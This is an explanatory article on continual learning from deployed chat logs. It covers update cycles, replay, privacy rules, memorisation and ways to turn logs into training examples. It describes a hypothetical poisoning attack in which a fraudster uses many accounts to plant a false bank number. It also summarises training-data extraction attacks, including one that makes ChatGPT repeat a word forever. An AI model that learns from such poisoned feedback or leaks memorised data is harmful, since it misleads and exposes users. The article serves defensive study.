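# Training a deployed language model on its users' conversations: screening, replay and slow updates

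## What it means to train a model on its own conversations

Training a deployed language model on its users' conversations means storing the conversations, selecting the exchanges worth learning from, and using them to train the next version of the model. This is a form of continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how systems can learn from new material over time without losing what they learned before. By contrast, a company that runs a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude ordinarily trains a model, releases it and leaves it unchanged until a successor replaces it. The training material comes from interaction logs, which record each conversation along with any ratings and any later actions of the user. Training changes the core weights, which are the parameters shared by everyone who uses the model.

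### Weights, and why a chat leaves them alone

A language model is a neural network, a large collection of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

Training adjusts those numbers. At each step the training program gives the network a stretch of text, looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, and turns it into a loss, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the network gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The program then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would move the loss,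 and shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the learning rate is a small number the developer picks. After one such step, the probability of "Canberra" might be 0.22 and the loss 1.51. The model uses the same weights for every other answer, so a step that improves its answer about Australia also slightly changes what it writes about cooking or tax law.

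A chat involves only the first half of this process. The model computes probabilities and writes its reply, but no program compares the reply with a right answer, computes a loss or updates the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the online AI publication Transformer, points out that a user's praise doesn't change the model's weights.

### Three places to keep experience

A user's correction affects the model only until the conversation ends, because it sits in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because the model has knowledge in its weights and a large working space in its context, but no way to move information from the context into the weights.

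Many products therefore add an external memory, a database of notes from which software copies relevant entries into the context of later chats. *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, from the data company Snowflake, gives an example. A sales assistant reported 11,450 orders for 2025 instead of 10,891 because it had counted test orders. A user clicked thumbs-down and wrote that the count looked too high. A language model drafted a diagnosis, the person responsible for the data approved a rule to leave out orders from the internal channel, and the system stored the rule. When a different user asked about the first half of 2026, the assistant retrieved the rule and answered 5,451. Without the rule, it had answered 5,734. This vendor demonstration on synthetic data shows how the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

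The third place a model can keep what it learned in conversations is its weights. Moving it there, by training between periods of use, is called consolidation. A consolidated lesson takes up no room in the context, and it can shape replies even when no search would have found the right note. It is also much harder to remove. Snowflake's data owner can delete a rule from a table, but a consolidated lesson is spread across a great many weights that the model also uses for other things.

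### Forgetting and poisoning

That sharing of weights causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on new data. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen, who taught a small network a list of word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, then a second list that gave the same first words new partners, such as locomotive–banana. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. People who learn two such lists forget the first gradually, and still recall more than half of it once they have mastered the second.

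Poisoning happens when an outside attacker plants data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a fraudster might open two hundred accounts and, from each one, ask for a bank's telephone number, object to the answer, supply his own number, and thank the model warmly when it repeats that number. Each log would look like a useful correction from a satisfied customer. A model trained on these logs may give the fraudster's number to other users, whereas without that training the false number would stay in his own chats.

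### The analogy with the hippocampus and the neocortex

McClelland and colleagues were trying to explain a puzzle about amnesia. Patients with extensive damage to the hippocampus and neighbouring structures deep in the brain can hardly form new memories of facts and events. They also lose memories from before the injury, in some severe cases from the previous fifteen years or more, but keep older ones. Experiments on rats found a similar pattern. Rats with damage inflicted within a day of learning something performed no better than chance, while those damaged later did much better. Memories evidently change their form or location with time.

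The theory of complementary learning systems explains this with two parts of the brain that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus stores an episode quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap little. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, changes its connections by small amounts and so learns what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent episodes in the neocortex, and each replay changes the neocortex's connections slightly.

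To show why the slow system has to be slow, McClelland and colleagues took a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned the new facts quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser degree plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, the network took much longer to learn them, but its existing knowledge was almost undamaged.

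Developers have borrowed this picture, comparing the interaction log to the fast store, the core weights to the slow one, and a training run to sleep. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts drawn from software-development conversations that another model had written, and they propose doing the same each night with a real user's chats. Their paper, *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, calls the theory a "useful analogy", but the analogy does not establish whether the method works. McClelland and colleagues used the behaviour of artificial networks to explain the brain, so the brain cannot serve as independent evidence about artificial networks. A hippocampus also doesn't take in the conversations of millions of strangers, some of them hostile. The penguin result carries over most directly, but it came from a tiny network, and only experiments on large language models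 can show how far it holds for them.

### An early version: the self-feeding chatbot

Chatbots that learn from their own deployment predate ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot". The researchers first trained a small model on up to 131,000 examples of small talk between people, then had paid crowdworkers chat with it. After each message, a classifier estimated whether the person was satisfied. If so, the system saved the person's next message as an example of what to say in such a conversation. If not, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the system saved the answer as a second kind of example. The researchers periodically retrained the bot on the old and new examples together.

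In the test, the model had to pick the right reply out of 20 candidates. With 20,000 human conversation examples to start from, the added material raised accuracy from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent. With all 131,000, it raised accuracy from 44.7 to 46.3 per cent. This gain was smaller, but the researchers got it without labelling any more conversations by hand.

When Hancock and colleagues also trained the bot on its own replies, accuracy on the full dataset fell from 44.7 to 39.0 per cent. Keeping only the replies with favourable satisfaction scores raised it to only 40.4 per cent. The bot's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. On a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, the best method based on the bot's uncertainty scored 0.56, while the classifier, which read people's reactions, scored 0.84.

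Two features of the experiment limit what developers today can learn from it. First, the conversations were small talk, in which both sides have the same role, so a person's messages are reasonable examples of what the bot should say. A request to repair a spreadsheet is unlike anything the assistant should write in reply, and Hancock and colleagues thought it unclear whether such messages would help where the roles differ. Second, they used every conversation unfiltered. The bot improved even though some crowdworkers misread the instructions or wrote poor replies, but none of them was trying to corrupt it.

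### The update cycle

A developer with an open door to the public needs more steps than Hancock and colleagues did. Take an invented provider whose assistant holds 10 million conversations a month, all served by one set of core weights, and which plans one update a month. (All figures about this provider are made up for illustration.) One full round, from collecting to release, is an update cycle:

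1. The provider collects the logs it may use and removes personal details from them.
2. It turns logs into lessons. A lesson is a training example made from a logged conversation: if a user had to correct the model in the third message, the lesson might pair the first message with the corrected answer.
3. A judge, which may be a model or a simple rule, decides whether the logged attempt succeeded and is worth learning from. Where nobody left a rating, it relies on implicit feedback, the evidence of satisfaction in what users say or do next, such as a correction, thanks or a repeated request.
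4. An auditor, a separate combination of models, rules and people, looks for malicious, unsafe or private material. The fraudster's bank number could easily satisfy the judge, since the user in the log seems delighted with it.
5. The provider mixes the surviving lessons with core data, the general pretraining, instruction and safety data that represents what the model must keep. Mixing in old data, or stand-ins for it, goes by the name of replay, and it is the counterpart of scattering penguins among the other animals.
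6. It trains a copy of the model on the mixture. It can adjust all the weights, or it can leave them frozen and train an adapter, a small set of low-rank matrices added to them (the usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation). The provider can later remove the adapter or merge it into the weights.
7. It tests the copy against the model now in service, on the new lessons and on everything the old model could already do, refusals of dangerous requests included.
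8. It releases the copy, to a small share of users at first, and keeps the old weights so that it can go back.

People alone could not do the judging and auditing. At two minutes each, reading a month's 10 million conversations would take about 333,000 hours, the full working month of some 2,000 employees. But automatic checks can miss many errors. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attempt at manipulation, the provider would receive 1,000 such attempts every month.

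### Offline cycles and updating during use

Some researchers want models that change while they run. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes Titans, a Google design whose memory updates while the model runs. A small module adjusts its own weights when it receives surprising input, and the core model stays frozen. A later Google method, the sleep framework of October 2026, separates learning from use again. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in short-term components during a wake phase, then stops taking input while it moves that information into longer-term weights and rehearses on text it has generated.

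The pause in an offline cycle matters a great deal when millions of people share the core weights, because the provider can search a fixed set of data before training on it and test a fixed candidate model before anyone uses it. Updating during use removes both checks. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that many proposals for regulating AI assume a moment between training and deployment when someone can run checks, and that daily updates would all but abolish it. He also asks how a developer would then stop users from planting hidden behaviour in the shared model. Chan makes a related point in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model. With a monthly cycle, that assumption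 stays roughly true between updates.

Because of the delay, a mistake that users corrected on the 3rd of the month keeps annoying other people until the next release. Feedback on an older model's mistakes is also slightly less useful. Hancock and colleagues retrained their bot halfway through collecting 40,000 pieces of feedback, so that the second half concerned the newer bot's mistakes. It finished 0.4 points more accurate than a bot whose feedback all came from the original version. The gain was statistically significant but small enough to give up for the chance to inspect the data.

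### Does the learning need to reach the weights?

People disagree about whether this is worth the trouble. Patel argued that it is in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). He says AI companies do best where they can run the same task thousands of times in a simulator, such as adding a missing feature to a copy of a software project. Nobody can rerun a court case or the founding of a company, so a model could learn much of what it needs for such work only by doing real assignments and making real mistakes. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing power already goes into serving users, which does almost nothing to improve the model.

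He doubts that written notes can fill the gap. In the later essay he imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each has one lesson and leaves notes for the next student. However long the line grows, no set of notes will let a newcomer play well on the first try.

Patel also describes the contrary view that if six months of an employee's experience fitted into the context window, a model could learn the job there without changing its weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that something close to this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 through better notes, summaries and retrieval from long contexts, though it reports that one recent model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual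 learning without a special method. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* argues, more practically, that routine weight updates first require good answers on privacy, forgetting, poisoning and rollback, whereas changes to memories and instructions are comparatively cheap and people can inspect and reverse them.

There are few direct comparisons. In the one by Dennis and colleagues, which used machine-written conversations, training the weights preserved far more than repeated summaries did, but a model with the whole original conversation in its context did better overall than either. Long contexts therefore work as long as the material fits, and the remaining question is what to do with material that doesn't.

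Whether a lesson belongs in an external memory or in training depends on the kind of lesson. Snowflake's rule about test orders takes one sentence, concerns one company and may be out of date next year, so it belongs in an external memory. Knowing when to ask a clarifying question before writing code is more like a skill learned through practice, and the chances to learn it are scattered across thousands of people's chats. The hypothetical provider would therefore want a memory for facts about one customer and a monthly training run for mistakes that recur across many.

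## Collecting conversations: consent, privacy and what a model can leak

The update cycle begins with recording conversations in enough detail that someone can learn from them weeks later. Suppose a clerk at a dental clinic pastes a staff list into the invented provider's assistant and asks for a spreadsheet formula that calculates overtime. The assistant assumes a 40-hour week. She replies that the clinic's contracts are for 38 hours, receives a corrected formula and writes "perfect, thanks". The exchange could teach the model to ask for the contracted hours first, but it also contains the names, pay and sick leave of nine people who have never used the assistant.

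### What a log has to contain

A log needs six things before it can serve for training:

- **The model version.** A newer version may already have stopped making the mistake.
- **The full context.** This means everything the model had in front of it, including the provider's hidden instructions, uploaded files and any notes fetched from an external memory. Without the staff list, nobody can tell whether the formula was right.
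- **The follow-up turns.** The clerk's remark about 38 hours is the only sign that the first answer was wrong.
- **Any ratings.**
- **An account identifier.** The provider needs it to honour a later refusal or deletion, and to limit how much one account can contribute, which is also a defence against attackers.
- **The consent status.** This records what the user had agreed to, for what purpose and on what date.

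The version number and the rating reveal almost nothing on their own. The context is the most dangerous part, because people paste in whatever the task requires and add more in follow-up turns when they explain what they meant. The user identifier connects a clerk's payroll question to her questions about her health or marriage. A common precaution is to replace her email address with a random code and let only a few employees see which code belongs to whom.

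Completely removing the link between a user and her conversations protects her better, but the provider can then no longer find them when she wants them removed. For example, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers read them, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Those copies remain even if the user deletes her history, because they are no longer linked to any account.

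Permission to store a conversation does not include permission to train on it, so the consent record has to name a purpose. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since 9 June 2026 the company has kept prompts and replies from its most capable class of models for 30 days, even for most business customers who had arranged for it to store nothing. It keeps them to detect attacks that show only across many requests. A training program that used every stored log would train on these conversations too.

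### What companies do with chats

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) compares 28 policies, notices and help pages from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Business customers' data was typically exempt by default, while consumers had to opt out, if they could. The study covers what companies disclosed, mostly in May 2025, and some disclosed little. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chat window.

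While the study was under way, Anthropic changed its policy of training on consumer chats only when users explicitly opted in. In August 2025 it announced, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), that every user of its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to decide whether to allow training. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, after which they could not keep using Claude without doing so. Anthropic presents this as a choice, while King and colleagues count it as training by default.

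The table gives the rules for adults in autumn 2026. The OpenAI row draws on the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*. The Anthropic row draws on the company's 2025 announcement and its *How long do you store my data?*. The Google row draws on Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones* (2026) and, for business accounts, *Gemini FAQs* from Magic Mirror Security, a security vendor. The Meta row draws on Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, the Stanford study and Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023).

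| Company | Consumer chats | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats | Business chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains by default | A switch, effective for new chats | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user's setting allows it | A switch, which also takes stored chats out of future training | Up to 5 years with the setting on, 30 days with it off | Outside the consumer training terms |
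| Google | Trains by default | A checkbox | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years after human review | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Meta | Trains by default | No way in the US; an objection form in the EU and UK | No fixed period | May use people's chats with a business's AI to improve its products |

The largest exception to these switches is for ratings. If someone who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic also stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. A clerk who has switched off training could therefore make a staff list available for training by rating a formula in the same conversation. Some products also have their own settings. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls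 FAQ*, the ChatGPT switch does not change the separate setting for the working environments of Codex, its coding assistant.

Google and Meta have both revised their rules since the Stanford study. Gemini users used to have to give up their chat history to keep their chats out of training. Google has since separated the two settings (*We're updating controls in the Gemini app*), so users can refuse training and keep their history. But if they turn history off, Google now keeps their chats for around two months, up from 72 hours. Meta's new terms in October 2026 widened its use of people's data for AI. According to Cole's *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026), people in the EU and UK could object to certain uses "for now". Meta may also train on messages that people share with its AI features (*Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*, 2025). A friend's private message could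 therefore be used in training without the friend knowing.

### Why models memorise, and how researchers measure it

A model has memorised a string if it can reproduce it word for word because the string was in its training text. A model that has never seen a particular ten-digit phone number gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so the whole number has a probability of one in ten billion and a loss of 23.0. Knowledge of grammar or geography doesn't help, so the model can lower the loss only by storing the digits. If training raises the probability of each digit to 0.9, the model will complete the number correctly in about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Unusual strings are therefore the ones a model has to memorise in order to predict.

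A model is much more likely to leak text that is repeated in its training data, because every copy pushes the weights the same way. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. But text that appears in a single document can also leak. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and inspected the 1,800 that seemed most likely to be memorized. They found that 604 contained text copied verbatim from the training data, including a person's contact details, and some of the copied text had appeared in only one document.

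Researchers can measure extraction by giving a model the beginning of a training document and checking whether the model continues it word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) did this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* and found that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. The share was higher for larger models, longer prompts and text repeated more often in the training data.

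A developer can also plant a made-up secret, called a canary, and look for it afterwards. Suppose the canary is "the door code is 481902". After training, the developer ranks all one million six-digit codes by how probable the model finds each one in that sentence, and calculates the canary's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

The planted code's exposure is 19.9, the maximum, if it ranks first, and 1, about what chance would give, if it ranks in the middle. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this measure. The measure suits a monthly cycle well because the provider can plant new canaries in every training set and knows exactly what to look for.

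A model that doesn't reveal its training data in ordinary use can still leak it under attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to print other text, and for about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. ChatGPT's training as a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text but had not removed it.

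Most of this evidence concerns pretraining. A monthly update is closer to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* that the amount memorised depended heavily on the task, and that dialogue was among the tasks with the most memorisation. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning methods in *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models* and found that training only the final layer left a model most open to attack, while training small adapters left it less vulnerable.

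*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) is the work most directly relevant to repeated updates. It reports that a model can begin to reproduce personal details from an earlier stage of training after it is trained on similar-looking details later. A detail that did not leak in March's tests might therefore leak after April's update. The fine-tuning experiments used models much smaller than today's assistants, so they show which risks to test for but not how large those risks are in current systems.

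Training a model to remember conversations can also conflict with protecting privacy. Dennis and colleagues trained a model on facts from conversations so that it would recall them later, but if a fact is a stranger's salary, recalling it is a leak.

### One customer's secret in another customer's answer

Software can restrict access to notes in an external memory by account, but it can't do this for information stored in the shared core weights. The software looks up the account before it fetches a note, so a note that belongs to the dental clinic never enters another customer's context unless the software has a bug.

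Suppose 300 employees of a phone maker use the invented provider's assistant to prepare the launch of a phone code-named Kestrel and priced at €349. After the next update, an analyst at a competitor asks what Kestrel will cost. The model may output the price with no record of its source, and the analyst may take it for public information. He can also try hundreds of phrasings for very little money. Excluding business accounts removes much of this risk, but not when employees use personal accounts for work.

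Developers can train a model not to repeat personal data from its training material, even if someone asks for it, as King and colleagues report Anthropic does. This surely helps against casual questions. But the attack on ChatGPT shows that memorized text can survive such training, and a price or a code name doesn't look like personal data. Developers can also train a separate adapter for each customer and load it only for that customer's requests. This keeps one customer's secrets out of another's answers, but it also limits what the model learns to that customer, so the clinic's correction would never help anyone outside the clinic.

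### Protections and their limits

**Removing identifiers.** Software can search logs for patterns such as card numbers and use a language model to find names and addresses. In the Stanford study, only Microsoft said that it strips specific kinds of identifier from chats before training. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. At this scale, even a good tool misses many identifiers. If a million of the invented provider's conversations contained identifiers and the tool completely cleaned 99 per cent of them, 10,000 would still contain some.

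The facts that remain after names are removed can also identify someone, as in "the only female orthodontist in our town, who is on leave after a breakdown." Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information. According to King and colleagues, the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

The provider can remove repeated passages, and the result on tenfold repetition suggests that this deduplication is well worth doing. But the 300 phone-company employees would each describe Kestrel in their own words, so a search for matching text would miss most of the repetition. The provider should also count duplicates before discarding them, since 5,000 people correcting the same formula is valuable evidence that the formula is wrong.

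**Excluding sensitive categories.** A classifier can drop conversations about health, sexuality, religion or union membership, and the provider can exclude minors, as Microsoft says it does for signed-in users under 18. The classifier will miss some conversations, and removing the ones it catches gives the model fewer chances to improve on the subjects where a wrong answer can do the most harm.

**Differential privacy.** This is the only protection here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The idea is that the finished model should be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data took part. Let D be the training data and D′ the same data without a single user's conversations. A randomised training procedure M satisfies user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

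Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number δ allows for a tiny probability that the bound fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of users. Epsilon (ε) says how far one person's data can shift the odds. At ε = 0 the data has no influence at all. At ε = 1, someone who thought it a coin toss whether the clerk's chats were in the training data could, after studying the model, be at most 73 per cent sure (leaving δ aside). At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97 per cent, which as a guarantee is worth very little.

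To achieve this, the training program works out at each step how each user's data would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. The model can still learn lessons that thousands of users support, but the noise mostly hides any lesson that depends on the clerk alone. Unfortunately, providers often hope to get rare lessons from their logs, since common ones already appear in ordinary training data.

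The guarantee protects one user at a time, so it does little to protect a price that 300 users mentioned. It also weakens over successive updates, because their ε values accumulate. By the simplest rule, a person who took part in twelve monthly updates at ε = 1 has a guarantee of only ε = 12, though more careful accounting gives a lower figure.

Differential privacy also makes models less capable. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy at ε = 2, and judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covered individual stretches of text, not all of a person's data. Noise can still help when the formal guarantee is weak. In *The Secret Sharer*, a small amount almost eliminated the exposure of the canaries, even when ε was far too large for a meaningful guarantee. A provider could reasonably use noise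 as one precaution among several and use canaries to check whether it works.

**Keeping learning on the device.** In federated learning, each phone computes a change to the weights from its user's text and sends only that change to a server, which averages the changes from many phones. The conversations never leave the phone, but the changes can reveal some of their text unless the system encrypts the changes or adds noise to them. The largest models also don't fit on a phone. Finally, the provider can't read the conversations the model learns from, which is a serious drawback for an assistant open to the public because no auditor could find the fraudster with his two hundred accounts and his false bank number.

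### Deletion, unlearning and European law

When a user deletes a conversation, the provider can remove the log within days, but this doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. What the model learned from the conversation is still spread through those weights, and every later training step has built on it. Anthropic tells its users that their data remains in models it has already trained and in training runs already in progress.

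A provider can be certain of removing a deleted conversation's influence by going back to weights from before the conversation and training again without it. A monthly cycle can make this practical. If the provider starts each update from the same original model and trains on all the lessons it still holds, a deletion in March takes effect in April's release. Starting from the previous month's weights instead carries the deleted conversation's influence forward indefinitely. Either way, the provider needs to know which logs went into each model.

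Researchers have looked for shortcuts, called machine unlearning. One method reverses the training on the unwanted text, which makes the model less likely to produce it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning lasts after quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. Developers routinely do this to save memory. Models that had unlearned material while preserving their other abilities retained 21 per cent of it on average before quantization, and 83 per cent after their weights were stored in four bits each. Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's details from the training data could lead a model to memorise other people's. After an erasure request, developers therefore need to run new extraction tests on the compressed version that customers get.

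The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Google claims "legitimate interests" as its basis for improving its models with chats, and relies on consent only for certain features, such as training on audio recordings. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, set out the test for such claims in *Opinion 28/2024*. The company must have a lawful and specific interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that people's own interests do not outweigh it, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. Using data about health, beliefs and similar matters generally requires explicit consent or another specific exception, and a clerk who mentions her colleagues' sick leave in a chat cannot give that consent for them.

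People can also object to the processing of their data and, under certain conditions, demand its erasure. An erasure request applies to a trained model's weights only if they contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores none, so people's rights apply only to its inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view later that year. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining people's data from it, through an attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant. Evidence that training data can be extracted from models makes that hard to assume and gives providers a legal reason to run canary tests. The board says regulators may order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data or even the model. The US Federal Trade Commission has forced three companies to delete both data and algorithms,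 but when King and colleagues wrote, it had not done so to any large developer of language models.

### From 10 million conversations to 6 million

The invented provider now applies its rules to one month's logs. It removes 2 million conversations from business accounts, 1.2 million from consumers who have opted out, 300,000 temporary chats, 200,000 from minors and 300,000 that a classifier marks as sensitive. That leaves 6 million. (All these figures are made up.)

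Those 6 million conversations are not a representative sample of the original 10 million. Suppose 2 million of the originals were about spreadsheets, of which 1.2 million came from business accounts and another 200,000 fell under the other exclusions. Only 600,000 would remain, and the share of spreadsheet work would drop from 20 to 10 per cent. The provider would then learn least about the work its business customers pay for. Opting out probably skews the data too, since lawyers, doctors and people with something to hide have more reason to do it. Rules like OpenAI's on ratings skew it further, because they include conversations from people who opted out only if those conversations pleased or annoyed them enough to leave a rating.

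The provider can detect some of this by comparing the mix of subjects before and after the exclusions. It could restore the share of spreadsheet conversations by using each one twice, but that would make the model more likely to memorise them. It would be better to use all 600,000 once and only 2.4 million of the other 5.4 million conversations. Even then, the remaining spreadsheet conversations will contain more household budgets than payrolls, and reweighting can't restore a kind of task that has disappeared from the data. To fill such gaps, the provider could ask business customers to opt in, or pay people to work through payroll problems with invented staff.

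## Turning conversations into training examples

Turning a transcript into a training example requires deciding which text the model should produce more often or less often, and in reply to what. The invented conversation about overtime between the dental clerk and the assistant shows that there are many ways to decide this. The hours worked were in column C, and the assistant's first formula was `=MAX(0, C2-40)`. After the clerk mentioned the 38-hour contracts, the assistant changed the 40 to 38, and she thanked it.

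Neither formula was the right first reply. The model could not have known the clinic's hours, so it should have asked for them or put them in a separate cell for her to fill in. Nobody wrote that reply, so it isn't in the log. The table shows what seven methods would use instead.

| Method | What it would train on |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The formula with 38, as a text to reproduce |
| Preference training | The formula with 38, as better than the one with 40 |
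| Rewriting from the follow-up | A new answer that the model writes after reading her correction, as better than the formula with 40 |
| Rewards based on her history | Her first question alone, with many new answers that a second model ranks by what she usually likes |
| Hindsight self-distillation | The formula with 40, with the token "40" made less probable because of her correction |
| Rule extraction | A rewritten answer that follows a rule such as "allow for the contracted hours" |
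| Knowledge extraction | New answers, guided by notes from many conversations, such as "full-time hours differ between employers" |

### Finding the feedback

Most experiments on real conversations use two public collections of about a million conversations each, which *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) contrasts. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, so its questions are often meant to test the models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs, and its conversations are longer and closer to ordinary work.

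*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. In 26.5 per cent of them, the user tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Another 4.8 per cent repeated the request with nothing new, and 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. The rest were opening requests or new ones. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent of messages were retries with feedback, so users in long conversations are mostly trying to get the answer they wanted.

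Such counts are rough, because models are poor at spotting feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. Even with an improved prompt, the model found only 36 per cent of the messages they marked as feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

The invented provider assumes 10 per cent of its 6 million conversations contain usable feedback, meaning the user either said what was wrong or clearly accepted an answer. That gives it 600,000 candidates.

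### Imitating accepted answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given answer. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but counts only the answer's tokens.

What the model learns depends on the text the program places before the answer. If the program includes the clerk's whole conversation and trains the model to write the formula with 38, the model practises using a correction it has been given, which it can already do. If the program includes only her first question, it trains the model to assume 38 hours for everyone.

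A model also can't learn what to avoid through imitation, and the answers in a log are often bad. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to imitate every assistant reply in WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favours conversations with feedback. The trained model's win rate fell from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its scores also fell from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge.

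That is a harsh test of imitation, since some of the replies came from older, weaker models and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A provider would train the model to imitate only accepted answers. But users rarely accept an answer explicitly, their politeness can be mistaken for satisfaction, and they sometimes praise the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS, these requests were also of lower quality, and many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

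### Training on comparisons

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same message and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For one pair, its loss is

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − ln( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the whole answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The positive number β sets how quickly the loss levels off as training makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The program averages the loss over all pairs.

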